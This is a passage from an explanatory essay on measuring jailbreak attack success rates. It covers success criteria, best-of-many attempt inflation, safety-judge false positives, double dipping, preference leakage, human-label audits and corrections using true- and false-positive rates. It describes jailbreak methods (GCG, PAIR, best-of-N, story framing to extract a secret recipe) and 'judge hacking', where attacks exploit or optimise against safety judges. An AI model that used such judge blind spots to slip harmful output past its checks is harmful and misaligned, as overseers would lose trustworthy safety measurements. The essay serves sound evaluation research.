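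Wan's own criterion combined the two questions according to how serious the request was. For weapons or hacking, a reply counted if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they would not work. For fake news or insults, it had to be able to cause harm, so obvious jokes did not count. Other researchers use different criteria. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply only if it is relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes replies that merely agree to help. But under JailbreakRadar, another published evaluator, expressing willingness can satisfy one of the three conditions for success.

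Four possible replies to a request for the bakery's rye recipe show how the criteria come apart:

| Reply | No refusal phrase | Gives a recipe | Reveals the bakery's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bedtime story with the real quantities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A bedtime story with invented quantities | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Of course, I'd love to help", and nothing more | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm sorry, I can't tell you that we use...", followed by the real quantities | 0 | 1 | 1 |

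The phrase search and the compliance test both give an ASR of 75 per cent, but they count different replies as successes. Counting disclosures, which are the bakery's own concern, gives an ASR of 50 per cent.

Whether a study should measure compliance or danger depends on its purpose. A developer who has promised that a model will refuse certain requests needs to know about every failure to refuse, including those that produced useless instructions, because the next reply may be more competent. A claim about danger needs evidence that the reply would help someone do damage. Counting compliance doesn't provide that evidence, even if the study's judge made no mistakes.

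### The case for a shared evaluator

One response to this disagreement is to have everyone use the same evaluator. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two widely used sets of harmful requests, each come with a fixed one. The argument is that even if the evaluator's definition of success is imperfect, everyone's results have the same imperfection and can at least be compared.

This means two papers can no longer disagree only because one of them counted jokes. There is also evidence that the fixed evaluators agree with human judgement. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human labels on two datasets. StrongREJECT's scoring method matched the labels on 89.5 per cent of replies in one dataset and 93.0 per cent in the other, and the HarmBench classifier also did well. JADES performed best, but it came from the same research as one of the datasets,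 and Mu cautions that an evaluator and a dataset with a common origin may share assumptions about what counts as success.

But a shared evaluator makes results comparable only if it errs equally often on the systems being compared. In Wan's experiment, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 labelled successes from Llama-3 but only five of the 22 from Llama-2. The requests and the attack were the same for both models, yet the classifier's errors made Llama-3 look less than half as vulnerable as Llama-2. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that even a fully standardised experiment can mislead when the evaluator's error rates differ between systems. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates, which they can learn only from labels that the evaluator did not supply.

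A paper can report results on a benchmark without using that benchmark's evaluator. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) applies one judge prompt of its own to six benchmarks, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Nguyen and Mu both used StrongREJECT's scoring instructions with a different language model from the original, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the accuracy checks on the original do not carry over. Papers that share an evaluator can also differ in how many attempts they allow each attack.

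### One reply or the best of 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and reported a success rate of 0.89 on a version of Llama 2, compared with 0.31 for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the two figures were produced. For GCG, Huang's team had generated one reply to each harmful request. For their own method, they had generated 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 model settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply, and the judge ruled on that one.

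The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $K$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1 per cent with one attempt, 39 per cent with 50 and about 98 per cent with 392 ($1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$). On these assumptions, a chance of about 0.6 per cent per attempt would be enough to produce an ASR of 0.89 with 392 attempts. The two published figures therefore measure different quantities and do not show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the different strings it tries during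 its search.

Goals vary in difficulty, so the average alone isn't enough to convert between single-attempt ASR and ASR over many attempts. For example, two assistants might be tested on the same 100 goals. The first gives in to each goal on 1 per cent of attempts, while the second always gives in to one goal and never to the other 99. With one attempt per goal, both have an expected ASR of 1 per cent. With 392 attempts per goal, where one success is enough for a goal to count, the first assistant's expected ASR rises to 98 per cent and the second's stays at 1 per cent.

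Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, and related settings. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, because many requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally.

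Repeating an unmodified request can produce nearly as high a success rate as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 per cent of the requests got at least one successful reply. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 per cent on that model with about 50 attempts, although the two studies used different judges. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. Their language-model judge classified at least one reply as successful for half of the requests, but for none when it was given only one reply per request. An informal reading by hand put the 100-reply figure at about 42 per cent.

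Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety, which is true if the attacker can keep trying. The best-of-392 figure applies to a competitor who can send the bakery's assistant thousands of messages, and the single-reply figure to a customer who asks once. Even for the competitor, the larger figure assumes that he can recognise success. If one of 392 replies contains the real rye recipe and the others contain plausible inventions, he may not be able to tell which is real. The evaluator has a related problem, because even a judge that rarely mistakes a failed attack for a success has 392 chances to do so.

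A success rate depends on how results from different attacks are combined, as well as on the number of attempts. Suppose half the goals are to get the bakery's recipes and half are to get its prices. The bedtime story works on all the recipes but none of the prices, and a message from a pretend accountant works only on the prices, but on all of them. Each attack alone scores 50 per cent. If a goal counts when either attack achieves it, the score is 100 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues found published papers that use the same label, "Top-1", for both ways of counting.

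### Test prompts that break no policy

A correct judge and a sensible counting rule cannot make a test valid if its requests were harmless to begin with. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, 31 to 52 per cent of the requests succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories 80 to 94 per cent did.

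Either the models were very unsafe, or many of the requests broke no rule. One adult-content request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly would not in two. The other seven were borderline. Several asked whether the model could produce campaign material, and a model might truthfully answer "yes" without producing any. The one clear violation asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it in the example replies that Chu and colleagues published.

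Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Only one of the ten requests reviewed clearly violated the ban, so that figure is weak evidence of whether the models enforced it. The policy is loosely worded, however, and other reviewers might classify some of the borderline requests differently. *CourtGuard* (2026), which audited benchmark labels that conflicted with the policy it was applying, reports that such conflicts often reflect different policies rather than mistakes. Whether a request is a valid test item depends on the rule being tested, so a study that borrows its requests needs to check them against the rule it makes claims about.

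### Writing the claim before the run

Evaluators can prevent many of these problems if, before they see any results, they write down the success criterion, the counting rule and the claim the result is meant to support. For the bakery, the criterion could be that a reply states at least three quantities from the real recipe. The counting rule could be that a goal counts as achieved if any of 20 replies meets the criterion. The claim could be that a customer who sends up to 20 messages is less likely to obtain confidential information from the new assistant than from the old one. The bakery's developer would then have known that an invented recipe was not a leak, even if the judge counted it as a success.

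Medical researchers make such commitments by preregistration, filing a dated plan before they collect data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes the practice as almost non-existent in AI safety evaluation. Gringras preregistered his own study, which had more than 60,000 scored replies. He also rescored replies with a keyword search for refusals instead of a language-model judge, and found that the change would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. Without a plan fixed in advance, a researcher could therefore influence the findings by choosing the scoring method after collecting the data.

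The plan has to specify the judge precisely. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers commit to the judge's prompt and model version, and disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot runs. Trying fifteen prompts may be legitimate, but readers should know that the final one could have been chosen because it gave the expected result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a public plan stated the intended claims before anyone built the evaluation. *EvalSafetyGap* calls for attempt budgets fixed in advance.

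It also helps to decide in advance how to report a disappointing result. For *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers archived their thresholds and the exact wording of each possible conclusion, including failure. The first three criteria failed, and the paper reports them as failures.

Evaluators can fix a criterion early and still explore. Wan labelled 520 replies in a pilot, used them to write the criterion, and left them out of the results. A red team that finds an unexpected kind of harm can report it as a discovery and write a criterion for the next round.

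A registered plan can still be wrong. Gringras registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and later realised that they tested factual recall. He registered an addendum with new questions and kept the old ones as a comparison. Because he had registered the purpose of the questions, readers can see both the error and when he corrected it. Without the plan, he could have relabelled the scores without anyone outside the study knowing.

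## Using the judge's scores twice

An evaluator who fixes a sound criterion in advance can still go wrong by using the same scores twice. If they use a judge's scores to choose which attacks, replies or test items to keep, and then to measure how well those did, they will report some of the judge's errors as findings. Neuroscientists made this mistake with brain scans, where it is easier to see because nobody has to decide what counts as harm.

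### A strong correlation from pure noise

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood flow in each of tens of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. To find out whether activity in some part of the brain is related to a trait such as anxiety, researchers correlate each voxel's activity with people's questionnaire scores. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that many published correlations were implausibly high. Noise in either measurement weakens a correlation, so even a perfect link between brain and trait should give a correlation no higher than the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. Reliability is roughly how well a measurement correlates with a repeat of itself. They estimated it at about 0.8 for questionnaires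 and 0.7 for scans, which puts the ceiling at about 0.75, but one study had reported a correlation of 0.96.

They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and got details for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had calculated a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and then used the same scans to report the correlation in those voxels.

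Vul and colleagues then simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels, using random numbers, so no voxel had any real connection with the trait. With 10 people, a voxel passes their threshold (a positive correlation with p < 0.01) if its correlation is above about 0.72, and about 100 of the 10,000 voxels do so by chance. An experimenter who keeps only those 100 cannot report a correlation below 0.72. Averaging their activity before calculating the correlation raises the result further, because much of the noise unrelated to the trait cancels out.

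If the experimenter scanned the same people again and looked at the same 100 voxels, the correlations would scatter around zero, because the original ones arose by chance. Vul and colleagues therefore recommend choosing voxels with half of the scans and measuring the correlation with the other half. A simulation published by MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, shows the same problem in a comparison of two experimental conditions. There was no true difference between the conditions, but a statistically significant one appeared when the same data were used to define the brain region and measure the effect, and using independent data removed this distortion.

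Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this double use of data "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. According to The Transmitter's *Flawed figures*, the team found it in at least 57 of 134 fMRI studies from five leading journals. Scientifically Sound's *Double dipping in science* (2019) puts the share at 42 per cent, with the analysis unclear in a further 14 per cent.

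Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but thought small samples and strict thresholds were the main cause. Sample size matters because with 100 people instead of 10, a voxel needs a correlation of only 0.23 to pass the same threshold, so a voxel that passes by chance tends to show a much smaller correlation. Fresh data would expose the inflation whichever explanation is right.

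Selection can also create a difference between two groups. Vul and colleagues discuss a study of jealousy in which activity at one point in the brain correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked that point because of its correlation in men, so selection could inflate only the men's figure. Random data could have produced the same contrast. A red-team study runs the same risk when it compares an attack that lets the judge pick the best of many replies with an attack that gets a single reply.

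### When the judge helps to choose the attack

Suppose a model gives only harmless replies to harmful requests, and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of those replies, with independent errors. If each request gets one reply, the ASR is 1 per cent. If each request gets 392 replies, as in the jailbreak study by Huang and colleagues, and any flagged reply counts as a success, the ASR rises to about 98 per cent, even though the attack has never worked. An attack with a real 1 per cent chance of success per attempt would produce the same ASR.

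This false ASR stays below 5 per cent only if the judge wrongly flags no more than about one harmless reply in 7,600. A validation set of a few hundred replies is too small to establish such a low error rate. Even a judge that made no mistakes on 500 harmless replies could still have a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent.

This is the bad case because it assumes that the judge's errors are independent. Replies to the same request resemble each other, so a judge that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the next. If the judge wrongly flagged every reply to 1 per cent of the requests and no other replies, the ASR would stay at 1 per cent however many attempts the attacker made. Real judges probably fall between these extremes, and an evaluator who allows hundreds of attempts needs to find out where.

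*A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes two kinds of judge hacking. In the implicit kind, the attack produces so many replies that the judge is likely to misjudge one. Best-of-N, for example, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates as most harmful. In the explicit kind, the attack uses the judge's scores as feedback. GCG-REINFORCE adjusts its string of characters to raise the judge's score, so it may find strings that produce harmless text the judge mistakes for harm, even though the designers of either attack did not set out to fool a judge.

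These attacks are less clearly separate from the rest than the paper's classification suggests. The paper lists PAIR among the attacks that work without feedback from a judge, but elsewhere describes it as refining its prompts with feedback from a safety judge.

Judges also steer attacks by giving advice, as in *CART*. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents an arena in which an attacking program and a defending program compete over the same target model. After each round, the judge can include a hint for each side with its verdict. The arena passes the hints on, and the same judge scores the next round. An attacker that follows the hints could get better at producing whatever the judge counts as success.

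Shen and colleagues reduce this risk for some goals by giving the target invented account numbers and other secrets. If the participants declare in advance which text would prove a leak, a match decides the round without the judge. The verdict on open-ended harm still depends on the judge. Shen and colleagues advise readers to treat those scores as estimates.

### When the defence resembles the judge

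A defence can also benefit from the judge's mistakes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that an output filter similar to the judge may get a near-perfect score without being effective on prompts where the judge fails. Let $F$ be 1 when the filter blocks a reply and 0 when it lets the reply through. The measured and true success rates are then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = P(J=1, F=0) \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{true}} = P(s=1, F=0)$$

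If the filter is a copy of the judge, $F$ always equals $J$. The measured rate must be zero, because the filter removes every reply that the judge would flag. The true rate is $P(s=1, J=0)$, the rate of successes that the judge misses.

Suppose the bakery's assistant leaks the rye recipe in 20 of 100 replies. It gives the ingredients as weights in 12 of them and as proportions of the flour in the other 8, and the judge recognises only weights. The developer builds a filter from the judge's prompt. The measured number of leaks falls from 12 to 0, while the true number falls from 20 to 8. The filter is worth having, but the measured number would still have fallen to 0 if the assistant had leaked proportions in 80 replies instead of 8.

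Training can produce a weaker version of this overlap. Developers often train a model on text written by a larger model, then use the larger model or a related one as a judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether such a judge favours the model trained on that text. They define three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the text: the two can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or both can belong to the same family.

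In their main experiment, the writer and the judge were the same model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues used each set of answers to train two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, and called the results students. They then set pairs of students against each other and had the large models choose the better answers. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

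$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right),\qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2},\quad A_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge awards its own student 60 per cent of the contests and the other judge awards that student 40 per cent, the average is 50 per cent and the score is 20 per cent. A score of zero means that, on average, students gain nothing from having their teacher as the judge.

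The scores ranged from −1.5 to 37.1 per cent across two sets of general questions. In an evenly matched pair, 37.1 per cent would mean that each student won about 69 per cent of contests judged by its own teacher and 31 per cent of those judged by the other judge. Pairs that included Gemini scored between 13.1 and 37.1 per cent, while the pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 never scored above 2.3 per cent. The bias grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data.

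The score compares two judges without a human verdict on which student answered better, so it can show that the choice of judge changes the result but not which judge is more accurate. Li and colleagues tested general chat quality rather than safety, so the 37.1 per cent figure should not be applied to verdicts about harm. In safety testing, a model may learn a style of refusal that its teacher rates highly, and then get a better safety score from that teacher than from other judges. Training and scoring overlapped even more closely in Ganguli and colleagues' harmlessness results, because they used the scoring model itself in training.

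### What 6,642 human labels found

Human labels can show how often a judge counts an attack as successful when people don't. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit from March 2026, ran five attacks on four openly available models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People rated the replies from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The auditors labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272, which makes 6,642 in total, although the paper also gives the total as 6,442 in one place.

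The labellers rated 1,437 replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. The paper reports these as 78 and 22 per cent, but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 of 6,642 is 22 per cent. The auditors had first run a version of StrongREJECT's judge on all the output and sent the labellers only the replies it flagged, so nearly four in five of the judge's flags in this collection were false. The labellers rejected these flags despite using a broad definition of harm. They counted instructions that would fail in practice as harmful if the model had tried to comply.

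A judge can do well in ordinary validation even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies, of which 10 are harmful. A judge that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest classifies 99.5 per cent of the replies correctly. But it flags 60 replies, and only 10 of those are harmful.

The paper's main result concerns four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The auditors tested them on 2,746 of the labelled replies, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. When requests were unmodified, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45 per cent of one model's replies and 58 per cent of another's. Changing the score threshold for flagging a reply would not have helped much. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one 48 to 64 per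 cent of the time, depending on the attack.

This near-chance accuracy applies to replies that StrongREJECT's judge had already scored as harmful. That selection removed the plain refusals that most judges classify correctly. If a judge is right about all 900 plain refusals and 54 of 100 difficult replies, its accuracy is 95.4 per cent overall but 54 per cent on the difficult ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore shows that judges do badly on the replies most likely to inflate an ASR, not that they guess at random in general or that the high agreement in earlier studies was wrong. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT's judge had scored as safe, so the audit can't measure how much harm that judge missed.

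The judge's errors changed the ranking of attacks. On Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of the four models, best-of-N had the highest ASR. It came last after the auditors multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack, which is the share of the judge's flags that were correct. To use invented figures, an attack with an ASR of 90 per cent and a precision of 20 per cent has a corrected ASR of 18 per cent. That is lower than the 30 per cent for an attack with an ASR of 50 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent.

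This correction assumes that each apparent success is based on one flagged reply. If best-of-N had ten flagged replies to a request, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 89 per cent. The auditors report the same pattern and recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. That helps only if a reasonable share of the flags are correct. With the wholly safe model and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 harmless flagged replies. The comparison on Gemma-3-1B is good evidence that best-of-N should not have ranked first, but weaker evidence that it should have ranked last.

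The auditors also found that replies did not become more harmful as the attacks continued to optimise. They showed people only flagged replies, so the early replies in the sample already looked harmful. This left less room for harmfulness to increase, which may partly explain the finding, as the auditors acknowledge in an appendix.

### Judges that agree and are wrong

An evaluator might hope to escape a single judge's mistakes by asking several. To test this, the auditors calculated a concordance score for each reply,

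$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of judges that flag the reply, and a term with $p$ or $1-p$ equal to zero counts as zero. The score is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split gives only 0.19. If agreement were a good sign of accuracy, the judges should have been most accurate on the types of request where they agreed most. They were not. On several types, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently contradicted the human labels.

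A second analysis shows more directly that the judges shared their mistakes. The auditors set one judge aside, found the replies that all the others had misjudged, and checked how accurately the set-aside judge scored them. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would have been about the same as usual. Instead, one judge's accuracy fell from 54 to 17 per cent, another's from 59 to 30 per cent, and a third's from 51 to 23 per cent. A majority vote among such judges would often repeat their shared errors. Comparing their votes can still help find cases to check, since a split vote shows that at least one judge is wrong.

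### Test items that suit the judges

The auditors' proposed remedy also has a double-use problem. They ranked the 100 types of request by how accurately the judges had scored the replies, and put the top 41 into a new benchmark called ReliableBench. They report that average judge accuracy rose from 57 to 70 per cent, although a caption gives the starting point as 53 per cent. The paper describes no separate set of labels for measuring accuracy on the chosen 41, so the ranking and the 70 per cent appear to come from the same data. Brain-imaging studies have the same problem when they select voxels by their correlation with a measure and then report the correlation in those voxels.

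A rough calculation shows how much luck could contribute. Suppose all 100 types were equally difficult, the judges' true accuracy was 57 per cent on each, and people had labelled 27 replies per type, the average in the balanced set. Some types would still look easier by chance. If all the judges made the same errors, their measured accuracy on the 41 types with the highest scores would be about 66 per cent. If their errors were independent, it would be between 61 and 62 per cent. In either case, their accuracy on new replies would return to 57 per cent.

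Some of the reported rise is probably real, because the judges tended to fail on the same replies, as they would if some requests were harder to judge. The auditors also broke the accuracy down by model and attack and found a similar pattern throughout, but these breakdowns used the same labels as the ranking. A cleaner test would be to choose the 41 types using replies from three of the models and measure judge accuracy on the fourth.

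Even a benchmark that passed this test would measure a narrower range of harms than the original. It would exclude types of harm that are difficult to judge, and the auditors suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to detect than explicit violence. A model that resisted violent requests but wrote propaganda freely could therefore look safer on the new benchmark than on the original.

JudgeStressTest, the paper's other new benchmark, consists of 971 replies on which at most one of the four judges was right. Those four judges can therefore average no more than 25 per cent accuracy on it, so their scores would be no evidence of how bad they are. The benchmark is more informative about a judge that had no part in choosing the replies. The auditors tested such a judge in their own check, setting it aside before they selected the difficult cases.

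### Separate judges for search, training and scoring

Attackers need a score to guide their search, and developers need one for training. Using a judge for either is reasonable as long as other evidence supports the final claim. An evaluator can use one judge to guide the attack, a different signal to train the defence, and a third judge to score the final test on new requests.

This arrangement would largely solve the false-alarm problem in the example of the wholly safe model. The search judge would check 392 harmless replies and pass on one that it had wrongly flagged. If the final judge also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, and its errors are independent of the search judge's, it would flag that reply only 1 per cent of the time. But if it repeated half of the search judge's errors, the ASR would be about 49 per cent. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that the two judges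 make different mistakes, because models with different names can still make the same ones.

*ARES* (April 2026) does this in part. It looks for harmful replies from a language model and for faults in the reward model that scores its replies during training. An attacking model builds prompts from ingredients such as a persona, a topic and a tactic. When an attack works, the system becomes more likely to reuse its ingredients, and the increase is larger when the judge gives a higher harm score. *ARES* first uses the resulting failures to repair the reward model, then trains the language model using the repaired version.

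Keeping the judge out of the repair stage helps prevent the language model from learning to produce whatever the judge rates highly. But the judge still picks the failures used for repair, and the researchers measure final safety with a language-model judge that has the same written instructions. If those instructions cause the judge to miss a type of harm, that harm could be absent from both the repair data and the final score.

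The measured improvement is large. The share of replies that the judge rated completely safe rose from 75 to 95 per cent on HarmBench, whose requests did not come from the search. When the researchers attacked the repaired system again, their rate of finding failures fell from 63.5 to 4.3 per cent. The repair also raised the reward model's score from 93.2 to 97.6 per cent on the safety part of RewardBench, a published test that compares a reward model's preferences with answers already marked as better or worse. This last result doesn't depend on the *ARES* judge, but it measures the reward model, not the replies users would see.

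To validate the judge, the researchers asked three security researchers to label 100 replies from the search stage by the same written policy. The three agreed with every "safe" verdict and, on average, with 96 per cent of the "unsafe" verdicts. This is good evidence that most of the failures used for the repair were real under that policy. The evidence about missed harm is weaker, because the paper does not report how many of the 100 replies the judge had called safe. If it was 40, full agreement would still be compatible with an error rate of about 7 per cent among the judge's "safe" verdicts.

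The sample also came from the model before its repair, while the final score depends on replies from the repaired model. Repair can change which failures remain, and when few remain, the ones the judge misses matter more. If the judge rates 95 of 100 replies as safe and is wrong about 5 per cent of those, the true number of failures is nearly 10 instead of 5.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a second language model, scored the same 100 replies and matched the first judge's "safe" verdicts 98 per cent of the time and its "unsafe" verdicts 97 per cent of the time. This agreement makes it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of one model, but two models can share an error, and the replies all came from the model before its repair. Another concern is that the judge, the language model, the reward model and the main attacking model all derive from the Qwen family. The researchers repeated the procedure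 with an attacker from the Ministral family, and the HarmBench figure was 96 per cent instead of 95. This is evidence against a large bias from using an attacker and judge of the same family, though the other three models were still from the Qwen family. A stronger check would have people label a random sample of the repaired model's replies, including many that the judge had called safe.

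## Checking the judge against outside labels

An evaluator can ask people to label a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their labels show roughly how often the judge misses real successes and how often it counts failures as successes. The evaluator can then correct the attack success rate for both errors. The algebra is simple, but getting labels that don't depend on the judge is harder, and medical researchers have run into many problems doing the equivalent.

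### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

Let $a$ be the true success rate, meaning the share of replies that meet the criterion $s$. The judge flags some of these replies, and the share it flags is its true-positive rate, TPR. It also wrongly flags some of the other replies, which make up $1-a$ of the total, and the share it flags there is its false-positive rate, FPR. When each goal gets one reply, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as the sum of the two kinds of flag:

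$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve this for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the bakery's first test, the judge caught all three real leaks, so its TPR was 1. It wrongly flagged 12 of the other 47 replies, so its FPR was 0.255. Correcting the measured ASR of 0.30 for these rates gives $(0.30-0.255)/(1-0.255)$, or 0.06, which is three leaks in 50.

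A single accuracy figure can't replace TPR and FPR. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each, but the expected ASR is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. We can work out the judge's error rates for each system from these figures. Because half the replies are successes, an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR minus FPR is 0.6, and the ASR is the average of TPR and FPR.

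| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 | (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 |

The whole gap between the two systems comes from the judge. An evaluator who pooled the labels from both systems to correct the rates would widen the gap from 14 points to 23. She would estimate a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23, which would give corrected rates of 0.38 for System A and 0.62 for System B.

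*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says researchers must justify this kind of shared calibration and should never adopt it by default. It recommends comparing TPR minus FPR across the models under test, and treats a large difference as a strong warning sign. A small difference is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. In the example, TPR minus FPR is 0.60 for both systems, so the comparison would show no difference. The evaluator would have to look at TPR and FPR separately, and the paper also asks researchers to report both.

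A weak judge magnifies every other error, because the formula divides by TPR minus FPR. If the ASR is off by 2 points, the corrected rate is off by 3.3 points when the difference is 0.6, and by 20 points when it is 0.1. If the two rates are equal, the formula is undefined. The judge then flags successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about $a$.

When successes are rare, the true success rate is hard to estimate even with a good judge. Suppose the judge catches 90 per cent of successes, flags 5 of 100 replies that people have labelled harmless, and gives an ASR of 5.85 per cent on the full test. If the FPR is exactly 5 per cent, the true success rate is 1 per cent. But five flags in 100 are compatible with an FPR anywhere between about 1.6 and 11.3 per cent, so the true rate could be anything from zero to nearly 5 per cent. Labelling more harmless replies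 would narrow this range, so most of the labelling budget should go on them.

### Error rates that change with the system and the attack

The bakery's judge had an FPR of 0.255 in the first test, but in the second it wrongly flagged only 1 of 46 replies, an FPR of 0.022. If the evaluator had used the first FPR to correct the second test's ASR of 0.10, she would have got a success rate of −21 per cent. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but an outdated error rate will more often produce a believable answer.

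Chouldechova and colleagues collect several cases in which published judges changed in this way. Andriushchenko's team found that both of their judges often misclassified the distinctive safe replies of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In their results, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 per cent, reversing the ranking. Some attacks can have a similar effect because they add strings of nonsense characters that make the target system reply incoherently, and the judge may misclassify those replies. Huang's team noticed that their judge was flagging replies that contained only the markers a model uses for an unknown word or the end of a text.

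These cases leave open whether the judges were reacting to the content of the replies or to the way the models wrote them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by starting with 100 replies that three people had already labelled, half harmful and half safe. A language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the earlier judge labels. The new labels matched the original human labels on 99 to 100 per cent of replies, so the rewriting had hardly changed whether people considered them harmful.

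Rewriting replies as stories changed what the judges flagged. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 per cent of the harmful replies in their original form and 36 per cent as stories. The miss rate of ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful stories than harmful originals, but it wrongly flagged 18 per cent of the safe stories, up from 12 per cent of the safe originals. Rewriting replies as bulleted lists made little difference to any judge. Each percentage is based on only 50 replies, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase amounts to 12 extra misses, and its exact size is uncertain.

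On the original replies, the HarmBench classifier had a TPR of 0.88 and an FPR of 0.22, which gives an ASR of 55 per cent when half the replies are harmful. On the stories, its TPR was 0.64 and its FPR was 0.14, which gives an ASR of 39 per cent for the same mix. An attack that asks for a bedtime story would therefore look much weaker than a direct request that obtained the same information. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 83 to 75 per cent, so a developer who reported accuracy alone would hide most of the problem. To compare attacks, an evaluator needs labelled replies from each attack as well as from each system.

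### What a small labelled sample adds

Labelling every combination of system and attack is expensive, and evaluators use judges to avoid that expense. One way to reduce it is to have the judge score everything, have people label a small random sample of the same replies, and use the sample to estimate the judge's average error. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. With $N$ replies in total and $n$ labelled ones, the simplest version is

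$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - J_j\right)$$

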